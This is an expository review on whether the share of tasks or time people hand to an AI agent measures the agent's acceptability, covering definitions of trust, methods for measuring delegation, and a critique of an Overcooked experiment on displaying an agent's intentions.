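# Delegation of control as a measure of how acceptable an AI agent is, and its relation to trust and team performance

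## Delegation, acceptability, trust and team performance defined

Delegation of control to an artificial agent means handing a program or robot a task or decision that a person could have dealt with alone. The agent may be an autopilot, a game-playing program or a software assistant, so long as it acts towards a goal alongside a person or on the person's behalf. The delegation rate is the share of tasks, decisions or time that people hand to the agent. Researchers sometimes use this rate as a proxy for the agent's acceptability, meaning how far a person judges the agent fit to work with or to take control.

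Suppose a driver's car has an assistant that can steer within the lane and keep its distance from the car in front, and she can switch it on or off whenever she likes. She switches it on along an empty stretch of motorway, takes the wheel back at some roadworks, and later hands over again. Acceptability concerns her judgement of the assistant, such as whether she finds it useful or irritating. Trust is an attitude, in this case her expectation that the assistant will hold the lane when a failure could injure her. Delegation is a behaviour, which here means switching the assistant on. Team performance is a result, such as whether she and the car together drift out of the lane less often than she did alone. A passenger could watch her delegate and count the drifts, but would have to ask about her judgement and her trust, or guess at them.

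### Acceptability and acceptance

A much-used definition of acceptance comes from research on driving aids. Van der Laan, Heino and de Waard (1997), in *A simple procedure for the assessment of acceptance of advanced transport telematics*, defined it as a person's direct attitude towards a system, a tendency to approach it or avoid it. Their nine rating items yield one score for how useful people find the system and another for how satisfying they find it. A driver might rate an assistant as useful but unsatisfying if it brakes sensibly but beeps throughout the journey. Later data give only weak support for separating the two scores. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2021), in *Method-oriented systematic review on the simple scale for acceptance measurement*, found ten factor analyses (tests of which answers cluster together), only two of which reproduced the two scores.

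Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) argue in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that a new technology must be reliable, efficient and useful to be acceptable, but that these qualities are not enough because users also want to feel in charge. The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects.

Some researchers use "acceptability" for what people think of a system before they use it and "acceptance" for what they think afterwards. *Technology Acceptance in Mobile Health* (Nadal, Sas and Doherty, 2020) compared this distinction with practice in 68 studies of health apps. Of the 51 that used the term "acceptability", 8 dealt with the stage before use and 34 with first or continued use, so most researchers in that field evidently don't follow the distinction. A broader sense of acceptability, as a judgement of fitness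 made before or after use, suits the study of delegation better because people form their opinion of an agent while they are handing it tasks.

Eight of the studies in the same review took actual usage as a sign of acceptability or equated the two. If acceptability just means use, delegation measures it by definition and there is nothing to test. Delegation is an informative proxy, and one that could be wrong, only if acceptability is something in people's minds that their behaviour may or may not reveal.

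### Trust

In one of the most cited definitions of trust in machines, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about people at work in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting person. They distinguish willingness to take a risk from taking it.

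The two definitions place trust at different points in a sequence that Lee and See take from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For Lee and See, trust is the attitude, and reliance (behaviour that depends on the agent) comes at the end. The willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe comes between them and is close to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects the two definitions with a simple model in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. The driver may think equally well of her assistant beside a line of lorries and on an empty road, yet be willing to use it only on the empty road.

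Lee and See kept trust separate from behaviour because behaviour also depends on a person's workload, grasp of the situation and self-confidence (belief in their own ability to do the task without the agent). A researcher who defines trust as reliance will attribute the effects of all these factors to trust.

Trust also differs from acceptability in content, even though Van der Laan and colleagues define acceptance as an attitude too. A person can find an agent pleasant or tiresome with nothing at stake, but Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) argue in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that trust becomes relevant only when the person is unsure how the agent will perform and faces some risk if it performs badly. Delegating a task whose failure would have no consequences is therefore poor evidence of trust, though it may still reflect a good opinion of the agent.

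Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine, because they think genuine trust responds to goodwill or commitment, which machines lack. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that even if this is right, whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust is a separate question. The evidence they review suggests that people do. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Evidence that people treat AI systems this way is probably enough for a science of how people behave with agents.

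### Delegation and reliance

Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two researchers in cognitive modelling, developed the fullest theory of delegation. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) defines delegation as a case where one party needs or likes another's action and includes it in its own plan. The definition is deliberately wide. It covers tacit cases, such as a driver who stays behind a snowplough and lets it clear her road without having asked. It also covers tasks that the delegating party could never do. Those tasks must be excluded when delegation is used to measure acceptability, because a person who cannot do a task has no choice between doing it and letting the agent do it.

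How does trust lead to such an act? Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation" and build it from beliefs about the agent. They express the degree of trust as a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = belief in opportunity × belief in ability × belief that the agent will do it

Suppose the driver is 0.9 sure that conditions allow the assistant to work, 0.9 sure that it can hold the lane, and 0.8 sure that it will do so for the whole stretch. Multiplying these gives a degree of trust of about 0.65. Multiplication captures well that a single weak belief is enough to lower trust, but it assumes that the three beliefs are independent. That is doubtful, because a single swerve could lower her confidence both that the assistant can hold the lane and that it will keep doing so.

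In Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, a person with high trust may still refuse to delegate, because there is a limit to the damage they will tolerate. If the possible loss exceeds that limit, the person refuses however unlikely the failure and however large the gain. Two drivers with the same trust of 0.65 may therefore decide differently, and the same driver may decide differently with a child in the back seat.

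Following advice is the first of three behaviours that researchers easily confuse with delegation. A driver who takes a turn suggested by a navigation program still makes the turn herself and could have refused. Everett and colleagues list delegating to a system and revising one's judgement on its recommendation as different measures of trusting behaviour, and note that many researchers treat such revision as persuasion.

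Letting an agent continue is also different, because it requires no action. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A record of that voyage would show almost complete reliance for a day, even though the crew were not continually deciding to delegate. Taking control back does require an action, but people may do it because they distrust the agent, because the road has changed or because they are bored.

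These differences affect what a delegation rate means. Suppose the driver switches the assistant on once and leaves it on for 38 minutes of a 40-minute trip. Her delegation rate by time is 95 per cent, but it reflects only one decision. If another driver decides at each junction whether to hand over control, and does so at 19 out of 20, her rate is also 95 per cent, and her repeated choices are much stronger evidence of what she wants.

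### Levels of automation

Delegation also varies in degree. Human factors researchers rank systems by level of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine performs and how much say the person keeps. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the machine suggests actions, acts only if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects. At the highest level, it acts without the person's input. As the level rises, the person moves from controlling the task directly to supervising the machine.

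Falcone and Castelfranchi similarly distinguish closed delegation, in which the person specifies every step, from open delegation, in which the person names a result and leaves the means to the agent. They also consider who checks the outcome. The person may check it, pass the checking to the agent or a third party, or leave the outcome unchecked. A driver who watches the road with her hands near the wheel and a passenger asleep in a driverless taxi both delegate the steering for the whole trip, so their delegation rates are equal, but the passenger has given up much more control. Comparing rates across agents makes sense only if the level and the arrangement for checking are about the same.

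### Team performance and its baselines

Team performance is the measured result of a person and an agent working together, such as score, accuracy or time. In Kohn and colleagues' scheme, outcomes come last, after trust and trusting behaviour, and depend on the system's accuracy as well as the user's trust.

A team result means little without a baseline. Suppose an airport officer screening bags alone judges 80 of 100 correctly, a detection program alone judges 90 correctly, and the two together get 86 right. The team gets 6 more right than the officer alone but 4 fewer than the program, which is the better of the two alone. A report that compares the team only with the officer will make the partnership look better than it is. When a task needs two parties at once, an agent-alone baseline may not exist, and researchers have to compare one team with another.

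The same numbers help to explain why behaviour and result can part company. If the officer hands over a share *d* of the bags at random, the expected team accuracy is

*T* = (1 − *d*) × *H* + *d* × *A*

where *H* is the officer's accuracy and *A* the program's. With *d* at one half, the team gets 85 right. Raising *d* from 0 to 1 changes the result by *A* − *H* in all, so if officer and program are equally accurate the delegation rate can go from nothing to everything without moving the score. To beat the better of the two, the officer must pick out the bags on which the program does better. The officer's opinion of the program enters the formula only through how many bags, and which, the officer hands over. A change in trust or acceptability without a matching change in team performance, or the reverse, is a decoupling.

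### From delegation to acceptability

The inference from delegation to acceptability rests on the plausible idea that people do not hand control to systems they strongly dislike. Pagliari and colleagues say that operators who do not readily accept a system may lose confidence in it and never delegate the task to it. They repeat a remark by Van der Laan and colleagues that designing an intelligent co-driver is wasted effort if nobody switches it on. Lee and See, for example, mention paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Delegation also appeals to researchers because it is an action, often with consequences for people who choose badly, whereas giving a favourable rating on a questionnaire has none.

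Pagliari and colleagues claim only that low acceptability *may* prevent delegation. If it always did, any delegation would show that acceptability was not low. Even then, little delegation would not show that acceptability was low, because other things might also keep people from delegating.

People can delegate control to an agent they do not find acceptable. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done, and they note that a lack of alternatives can have the same effect. They were writing about trust between people, but the point seems to apply by analogy to the acceptability of machines. For example, a haulage firm that orders its drivers to keep the lane assistant on will record a high delegation rate whatever the drivers think of the system. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural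 study of AI in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. This finding may not hold for delegation, because people who take advice still make the final decision themselves.

People can also accept an agent without delegating to it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or would spend more effort engaging it than they would save. Everett and colleagues report much research in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. A driver who thinks well of her assistant may also keep control because she considers herself the better driver.

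Giving people a free choice, with a workable alternative to the agent, removes much of the first of these two failures but does little about the second. A high delegation rate under free choice is therefore fair evidence that people find the agent at least tolerable. A low rate is much harder to interpret, because effort, lack of time and self-confidence hold people back when they are free to decide.

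## How willingness to hand over control is measured

A delegation rate depends on whether researchers count choices, minutes or tasks. Researchers can also record how much freedom a person gives the agent or how often the person takes back control, or they can ask people how willing they are to hand over control. These measures can give different results even for a single session.

Kohn and colleagues reviewed the literature up to June 2020 and listed 30 measures of trust in automation, nine of them behavioural. They described delegation as a "relatively novel" measure, and as "a strong indication of trust" when the person could have done the task themselves, because delegating takes an action and reliance may not. They cite *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) as the representative study. In it, people made simulated choices about delegating tasks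 to a robot, and those choices depended on their estimates of the robot's capability and intention as well as on their overall trust.

Delegation was partly a new label for an existing kind of measure. Kohn and colleagues' review gave it an entry separate from reliance and from intervention (taking control back), but the review's reference list includes a 1989 doctoral thesis by Bonnie Muir on operators' trust in automatic controllers and the percentage of time they spent using them.

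Kohn and colleagues were also cautious about treating any such behaviour as evidence of trust, because it also depends on workload and risk. They advised researchers to pair behavioural measures with a questionnaire and check that the two agree, which few had done.

### Counting choices and timing control

The simplest instrument is a yes-or-no choice. On each trial the participant either does the task or gives it to the agent, and the delegation rate is

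*D* = *n* / *N*

where *n* is the number of trials handed over and *N* the number of trials in all.

Studies differ in what they count as delegation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses a binary choice between relying on the AI's output and acting independently, and counts adopting an answer the AI has proposed as delegation. A person who reads an answer and accepts it therefore gets the same score as one who hands over the question without seeing an answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, separated the two in a trivia tournament between teams of people and AI agents. They recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an agent answer on the team's behalf and 1,440 about what to do with an answer already on the screen. The distinction matters because people can judge the answer itself only if they have seen it, and otherwise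 have to rely on their judgment of the agent.

A yes-or-no choice also does not measure how strong the preference is. A person who slightly prefers the agent on every trial scores 100 per cent, and so does one who would never do the task alone.

Counting messages instead of choices can also misstate how willing people are to delegate. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks in a program for managing a website's posts and users. Of these students, 25 could use either the ordinary screens or an AI assistant, another 25 were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, and 23 had no assistant. The researchers measured use of the assistant by the number of messages each person sent it, a count they call coarse. Someone who needs three messages to get one post deleted therefore looks more willing to delegate than someone who needs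 one.

In Dizon and colleagues' data, about half the variation in use of the assistant lay between people. The type of operation made no significant difference, even though deleting a record is riskier than reading one. A difference in delegation rates between two small groups using different agents may therefore reflect who happened to be in each group, so it is safer to have the same people use both agents. Dizon and colleagues suspect that a stable tendency to trust machines explains the variation between people, but they took no trust ratings and could not test the idea.

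For continuous tasks such as steering, researchers usually measure the share of time under automatic control:

*D*(time) = time under the agent's control / total time

Time spent under automatic control is easy to log, but this measure gives a quiet minute the same weight as a critical one. It also depends on how reluctant people are to switch between manual and automatic control. Kohn and colleagues cite a proposal by John Lee and Neville Moray, two early researchers on trust in automation, that operators tend to prefer manual control but dislike switching in either direction. A long stretch of automatic control may therefore reflect a preference for the agent or only a reluctance to switch it off.

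The control proportion compares the two parties directly. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, define it as

*C* = (*a*ᵣ − *a*ₚ) / (*a*ᵣ + *a*ₚ)

where *a*ᵣ is the number of actions the robot executes and *a*ₚ the number the participant executes. It runs from −1, when the person does everything, to +1, when the robot does. For the same set of actions *C* equals 2*D* − 1, so it carries the same information as a delegation rate on a different scale.

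Suppose the agent steers for seven minutes of a ten-minute session but makes only 10 of the 40 decisions about where to go. The delegation rate is 70 per cent by time and 25 per cent by decisions. Using minutes instead of actions in the formula gives a control proportion of +0.4, and using decisions gives −0.5, so the agent was mostly in charge by the first measure and the person by the second. This could easily happen if the person leaves the long straight stretches to the agent and takes over at the junctions. Both figures are correct, but the share of time is better for studying how long people are content to let the agent run, and the share of decisions for studying what they entrust to it. A researcher who reports only one should say which, and ideally should choose it before seeing the data.

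Counting actions can also overstate how much control a person hands over, because a bad robot may need more actions to cover the same distance. Some participants in Conlon and colleagues' study had a robot that moved at random about half the time. If a person drives 10 steps and a competent robot covers the rest of the route in 20, the control proportion is 0.33. If a wandering robot needs 40 steps for the same stretch, the proportion rises to 0.6, although the person has handed over no more of the journey.

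### Weighting tasks and grading autonomy

Handing over the frying pan seems to show more trust than handing over the dishcloth. Ringe and Porzel (2023), in *Towards a Task-based Metric for Measuring Trust in Autonomous Robots*, propose to take account of this in a virtual-reality kitchen, where a participant cooks a recipe and can order a robot to do any part of it. They would score each delegated task on four aspects:

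- difficulty, judged by the number of tools the task needs, its share of the total time and the number of concepts an agent must know to do it
- risk of injury to the person or damage to the robot
- how hard a mistake would be to put right, including whether the ingredients are expensive
- whether the person supervises the robot or steps in

Ringe and Porzel give no formula, but a weighted delegation rate could take the form

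*D*(weighted) = sum of the weights of the tasks handed over / sum of the weights of all tasks

If a cook has the robot wipe the counter, fetch a bowl and measure the flour, but fries the mushrooms herself, she has delegated three of the four tasks, or 75 per cent. If frying has a weight of 5 and the other tasks a weight of 1 each, her rate is 3 out of 8, or 37.5 per cent. The result depends heavily on the weights, and Ringe and Porzel had not yet determined theirs but planned to do so in a user study.

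Even good weights would leave some difficulties. Someone might delegate without trust because the task is boring, tedious or disgusting, or because they are unable to do it. Ringe and Porzel call these reasons "discount factors". They also note that an inexperienced cook may think sautéing onions is easy where a better cook does not, which suggests that the weights should vary from person to person. Participants must also finish the recipe as fast as possible, which gives them another reason to delegate. The designers included this rule so that nobody would do everything alone, but it means that some of the delegation will be due to time pressure.

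Researchers can also record the level of automation that a person chooses, for instance in the approval settings of a commercial agent. These levels have an order, but the step from suggesting to acting with approval may not be the same size as the step from acting with approval to acting alone, so an average level has no clear meaning.

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) used a scale of this kind. Its 56 participants, all with engineering backgrounds, examined an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. After each one, they chose whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully. Over 392 trials, they chose rejection 114 times, checking 230 times and full delegation 48 times. The delegation rate is 12 per cent if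 only full delegation counts and 71 per cent if checked use counts as well.

The middle option is very broad because, as Chiatti and colleagues point out, it covers both glancing at one part of the video and working out the answer again from scratch. They propose that researchers instead observe real work and log how much the person hands over, what checking they do, and whether they take control back when something goes wrong. In their view, a person who delegates a great deal and steps in promptly may be overseeing the agent better than one who delegates little and never checks its work. That seems right, but they have not yet built or tested the method.

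### Taking control back

If the agent starts in charge, researchers can measure unwillingness to hand over control by counting how often the participant steps in. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Agent Collaborations*, built a video game for this purpose. An agent aims at incoming missiles while the participant fires, and the software logs each time the participant corrects the aim. The researchers argue that corrections could track trust as it changes during a session, whereas questionnaires before and after measure it only at those moments. The paper proposes comparing agents whose aim is off in different ways, but reports no results.

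The number of corrections depends on how often the agent errs. Suppose one agent misses 20 times and another 4 times, and a player corrects half the misses of each. The player makes 10 corrections for the first agent and 2 for the second, despite being equally ready to step in with both. Dividing by the number of misses removes this problem, but it does not help when a player makes no corrections because they have stopped paying attention.

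Gor and colleagues used a more deliberate way to take back control. Their teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, which stopped it from answering in the part where players race to respond. The team still saw the agent's suggestions in another part of the game, so it could deny the agent control and keep its advice. Muting is thus a clear sign that a team does not want the agent to act alone, but the team may still find its advice useful.

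### Asking people

Researchers can also ask participants afterwards how much of the work the agent did, as in the Overcooked experiment. This measures the perceived share of the work, which may differ from the share participants chose to hand over. An agent that took every task before its partner could reach it might be rated as doing most of the work, even though the partner never agreed to this.

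Questionnaires about willingness avoid that confusion by asking about permission. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveys people about AI agents in everyday life and work. Respondents say how far they trust an agent in each scenario and how much they would want AI to lead. They also say how far they trust a human worker and a human-AI team, so researchers can compare a low score for the agent with scores for the alternatives. Surveys can cover tasks that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. But respondents who say yes don't actually give up any control, and they may not know what they would do in a real situation. Chiatti and colleagues' three policies have the same weakness, because participants lost nothing by their choices, which had no effect on the next trial.

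### Delegation beside trust ratings

Several experiments have recorded delegation and trust together. In *Delegation of a task to a partner*, Maehigashi, Miwa and Kojima (2018) had 41 students keep a circle on a line that scrolled down a screen. At any time, the students could steer the circle themselves or let a partner do it. The partner was always a program, but the researchers told one group that it was an automatic system and the other that it was another student in the room. Across 25 trials of 40 seconds each, the researchers varied how well the partner and the student could steer, each at five levels from 30 to 70. The students knew that these capabilities had changed but not how. At the end, they rated their trust in the partner once, on a seven-point scale.

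Trust correlated with the share of time delegated at *r* = .52 among students who believed they were working with a machine, and at a non-significant .14 among those who believed their partner was human. Maehigashi and colleagues conclude that trust and delegation go together only with machines, but they analysed 20 people in each group, which is too small a sample to support such a firm contrast. The standard test for a difference between two correlations gives a *z* of about 1.3, below the 1.96 required for significance. The figure of .52 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .1 to .8.

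The low correlation in the other group may reflect an effort to share the work equally. Students with a supposedly human partner delegated 51 per cent of the time on average, with little spread, and three of them wrote that they had tried to split the work evenly. If nearly everyone aims for half, delegation cannot vary much with trust. Between the groups, trust and delegation did move together, as students trusted the supposed machine less (4.9 against 6.0) and delegated to it less (42 per cent of the time against 51).

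The most useful result for judging the measure is the curve that Maehigashi and colleagues fitted to the machine group:

*D*(time) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(0.059 + 0.038*P* − 0.046*S*))

Here *P* is the partner's capability and *S* is the student's own. With the student's capability fixed at 50, raising the partner's from 30 to 70 lifts the predicted delegation rate from 25 to 60 per cent, as one would expect of a measure of the agent. But with the partner's capability fixed at 50, raising the student's from 30 to 70 cuts the rate from 64 to 22 per cent, even though the agent has not changed. Anyone who treated the delegation rate as a direct measure of acceptability would conclude that the agent had become far less acceptable.

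In an experiment by Conlon and colleagues, the division of control between people and a robot changed, but people's trust ratings hardly did. The researchers recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a map containing craters, which ended the task, and debris, which threw the robot off course under automatic control. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. In some tasks the robot first reported its confidence of reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good". This report was based on 100 simulated runs on that map for some participants and was random for others. All participants also did tasks without a report.

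When the simulation-based reports were poor, people drove much more themselves than when the reports were good, and there were fewer failures than without reports. But ratings of the robot's capability and reliability were only slightly higher than in tasks without a report, and neither difference was significant (*p* = .06 and .25). Participants did use the scales to distinguish good driving from bad, rating a robot that drove well about one standard deviation higher on both than one that drove partly at random.

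The timing of the ratings may explain why delegation appears decoupled from trust. Participants rated the robot once after each group of four tasks, whereas the control proportion could change with every map, so one rating could not rise for a good report and fall for a bad one in the same group. A person may also take over because they believe the robot's report that it will probably fail, so taking over does not necessarily mean distrust. Conlon and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire captured trust in the robot's driving but missed trust in its self-assessment. They also saw that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so control depended on what the robot reported as well as on its ability.

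Chiatti and colleagues avoided the timing problem by asking for a trust rating on every trial, just before the choice of policy. Trust and delegation correlated at .52 over all trials. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, the odds that they would choose a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. But in 79 per cent of the 217 trials with high trust, the participant chose to check the output or reject the help. Of the 48 cases of full delegation, 45 came with high trust. Full delegation was therefore good evidence of trust, but participants who withheld it did not necessarily distrust the AI. However, a person who has just rated their trust may pick the policy that seems to fit the rating.

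Earlier research is similarly divided. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites some work that treats trust as a primary driver of delegation and other work in which people's reported trust does not match how much they actually rely on AI.

Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, observed people redistributing control during games of a chess variant that splits each move in two. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which piece of that type to move and where. Eight club players, from novices to advanced, chose one of the two roles on every turn and left the other to an AI teammate of intermediate strength. After discarding opening moves and positions already decided, the researchers had 381 choices, of which 192 were for the hand and 189 for the brain. Players changed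 role 133 times.

An overall rate would be almost exactly 50 per cent and would hide all those changes. It would also be hard to interpret, because the AI does half of every move in either role. Nargund and colleagues treat the brain as the higher level of control, but a player who lets the AI choose the piece and then finds the best square for it has given up little control.

Before playing, the participants said which role they would prefer with teammates of various strengths. Only three of the eight then behaved as they had said. This is evidence against using stated willingness as a substitute for behaviour, although eight people is a very small sample and the players did not know how strong their teammate was. Their trust score afterwards averaged only 2.9 out of 6, even though they had handed part of every move to the AI. Moves after a change of role were also worse, losing about 0.43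 pawns on average, compared with 0.33 when the role stayed the same. Switching may not have caused this difference, because players tended to change role in more critical positions, where good moves may have been harder to find.

### What validation would require

To validate a delegation rate, researchers would have to show that it agrees with ratings by the same people. The two correlations of about .5 mean that one measure accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the other, so the measures are related, but not closely enough for delegation to replace the questionnaire. Both correlations are also with trust, whereas the natural comparison for acceptability would be a scale such as Van der Laan and colleagues' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction. Nargund and colleagues came closest by asking about satisfaction, which averaged 2.6 out of 6, but their players could not refuse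 the AI's help.

People should also delegate more to a better agent when the task and their own ability stay the same. The line-tracing curve meets this requirement, as do the results from the trivia teams, which muted agents less when the agents had recently been accurate and more on topics where the agents were weak. Meeting it is necessary but not enough to show that delegation measures acceptability, because people who only want to win will also delegate more to better agents. A stricter test would be whether people delegate less to an irritating agent than to an equally capable one that is not irritating.

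Participants must also be able to decline the agent without penalty. Conlon and colleagues let people drive the robot manually but deducted bonus points for doing so. Each task began with 5 points, and a participant lost 0.1 per manual move, 3 for giving up and all 5 for failing. If a route takes 30 moves and the participant is sure to complete it by hand, driving manually leaves 2 points. Letting the robot drive earns more on average if its chance of failure is below 60 per cent. A participant who wanted the money would therefore hand control to a robot that they expected to fail half the time. Dizon and colleagues came closer to offering a choice without penalty, with a group that could use either screens or the assistant.

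Finally, participants should lose something when they delegate badly, or a high delegation rate may only mean that they do not care about the result. The trivia tournament handled this well. A wrong answer by an AI teammate before the end of the question lost the team 5 points, and any wrong answer shut the team out of that question. Because every outcome had a score, Gor and colleagues could also compare the teams' muting with the best possible policy, chosen with perfect foresight. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active, and the teams captured 79 per cent of the possible gain. But 73 per cent of muting decisions came later than ideal, because teams knew nothing about the agents at first and had to learn their weaknesses by watching them fail. Delegation rates would therefore mainly reflect people's expectations of an agent in the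 first few questions and its observed performance by the last few.

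## The Overcooked experiment that separated acceptability and trust from team score

In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) describe an experiment in which people trusted a game-playing agent more when they could see what it was about to do, but scored no better with it. They concluded that acceptability and trust seem to be decoupled from team performance. They measured trust with a questionnaire and used delegation as a proxy for acceptability, even though nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to delegate anything.

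Much research on explainable AI focuses on explaining why a system produced a certain output. Le Guillou and colleagues thought that someone working beside an agent mainly needs to know what it will do next, because people who act together rely on predicting each other. They therefore tested intention-based explanations, which display the agent's next action and its goal. They expected these to improve both people's opinion of the agent and the team's score.

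### The game and the two groups

Overcooked is a cooperative cooking game. The researchers adapted a simplified version that Micah Carroll and colleagues published in 2019 for studying cooperation between people and AI. Two cooks share a small kitchen with dispensers for onions, tomatoes and dishes, a pot and a serving area. To make a soup of two onions and one tomato, a player carries the ingredients to the pot one at a time, starts cooking, fetches a dish, fills it and takes it to the serving area. One cook can do all of this alone, but two can share the work if they avoid duplicating steps and bumping into each other. The participant controlled the cook in the blue hat and had 50 seconds per mission to deliver as many soups as possible.

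The other cook was a program running a basic algorithm that the researchers adapted from Carroll and colleagues' planning agent. Both groups played with the same program, so the display was the only planned difference between them.

The researchers recruited 32 women and 28 men aged 20 to 35 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to two groups balanced by gender. The control group saw only the kitchen. The informed group also saw the agent's intentions, divided into three levels following the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie. Distal intentions concern the overall goal, proximal intentions concern the action to take now, and motor intentions concern the movement itself. In the kitchen, these were roughly the recipe, the next item and the next step.

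After three practice games, everyone played five blocks of ten missions. Every block used the same ten kitchens, but the researchers rotated or transposed them each time so that players gained less from knowing a layout. Participants took a median of 62 minutes and earned £7.50. Le Guillou and colleagues mention no bonus for a high score, so players apparently risked little by relying on a poor partner, which makes the game a mild test of trust.

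At the end, participants rated their agreement with 23 statements on a five-point scale. The statements came from a questionnaire by Guy Hoffman, who studies how smoothly people and robots work together, and yielded four scores:

- trust in the agent
- the agent's relative contribution to the team
- working alliance, meaning the quality of the partnership
- fluency, meaning how smoothly the two worked together

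Le Guillou and colleagues report that a factor analysis supported the grouping of statements for contribution, working alliance and fluency. They do not report the same for trust, so it is less clear that the trust statements measured a single thing.

### What differed between the groups

The researchers compared the ratings with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks everyone's answers and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They compared scores and key presses with an analysis of variance that accounted for both group and block. They treated *p*-values below 0.05 as significant.

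| Measure | Informed group compared with control group | Test statistic | Reported *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's rated contribution | Higher | *W* = 590.5 | 0.019 |
| Trust | Higher | *W* = 574.5 | 0.028 |
| Fluency | Marginally higher | *W* = 556.0 | 0.056 |
| Working alliance | No significant difference | not given | not given |
| Team score | No significant difference | *F* = 0.815 | 0.370 |
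| Keys pressed | Fewer | *F* = 4.151 | 0.046 |

The *W* values indicate how large the differences were. Pairing each of the 30 informed participants with each of the 30 controls gives 900 pairs, and *W* is the number of pairs in which the informed participant gave the higher rating, with ties counting half. The informed participant rated the agent's contribution higher in about 66 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the display had no effect. The figures for trust and fluency are 64 and 62 per cent. These are moderate effects, and the "significant" result for trust is hardly different from the "marginal" one for fluency.

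Scores rose from block to block as people practised (*F* = 24.485, *p* < 0.001), so players had room to improve and the score was sensitive enough to show it. Yet the informed group scored no higher than the control group.

The researchers separately counted useful actions, such as picking up an ingredient, starting the pot or delivering a soup. The number of useful actions by both cooks correlated with the score at *r* = 0.90, compared with 0.65 for all actions. Informed participants pressed fewer keys than the controls but performed about as many useful actions. Le Guillou and colleagues infer that the informed participants played more efficiently because they could adapt to what the agent was doing.

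This is plausible, since a player who sees that the agent is going for an onion can save herself the trip. But she could have used the time she saved to make more soup, and the scores show no sign of that. She may also have pressed fewer keys because she was busy reading the display. This comparison was exploratory, and a *p*-value of 0.046 is too weak to settle which explanation is right.

### From a choice to delegate to a rating of contribution

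Le Guillou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of acceptability. As a substitute, they cite the fourth experiment in Quentin Vantrepotte's doctoral thesis, *L'incertitude et la machine* (Université Paris Sciences et Lettres, 2022), for the view that a person's choice to delegate control to a system may serve as a proxy for the system's acceptability. But they do not describe that experiment or report how closely people's choices matched their opinions of the system, so readers cannot tell from the paper how good the proxy is.

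Pagliari and colleagues, including Berberian, had already argued that poor acceptability may keep people from delegating. This argument applies only where people can choose whether to hand over a task.

The Overcooked players could not choose whether to delegate control to the agent. It cooked throughout every mission, and the researchers describe no way to assign it a task, stop it or play without it. Players could leave more of the work to the agent by doing less themselves, but the researchers did not record whether this was intentional.

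Le Guillou and colleagues inferred delegation from how much of the teamwork people credited to the agent after fifty missions, rather than from a choice to delegate. They interpret the informed group's higher ratings as a feeling of having given the agent more control, which they think "likely" indicates better acceptability. In the abstract, they write less cautiously that sharing intentions leads to greater acceptability "by means of delegation of control towards the AA [artificial agent]".

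People could credit the agent with more work because they notice more of what it does. In a fast game, a player watching her own cook may not notice the agent put a tomato in the pot. If a display shows this action beforehand, the agent's work is easier to see, and she would rate its contribution higher even if she gave it no more control and liked it no better. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the one Le Guillou and colleagues prefer, because the display that might have made the agent more acceptable also made its work more visible.

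The data give some reason to prefer the visibility explanation. The researchers calculated the agent's actual contribution from the useful actions and found that the display affected the rated contribution more than the actual one. The comparison is rough because the rating uses a five-point scale and the actual contribution is a fraction. They recommend that future studies ask people for a percentage, which would make the two directly comparable.

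Their explanation of the key presses creates another problem for the proxy. They argue that informed players were coordinating with the agent rather than sitting back and letting it work, because sitting back would have increased the agent's actual share. If so, the players gave up little or no extra control, and there was hardly any delegation for the ratings to reflect.

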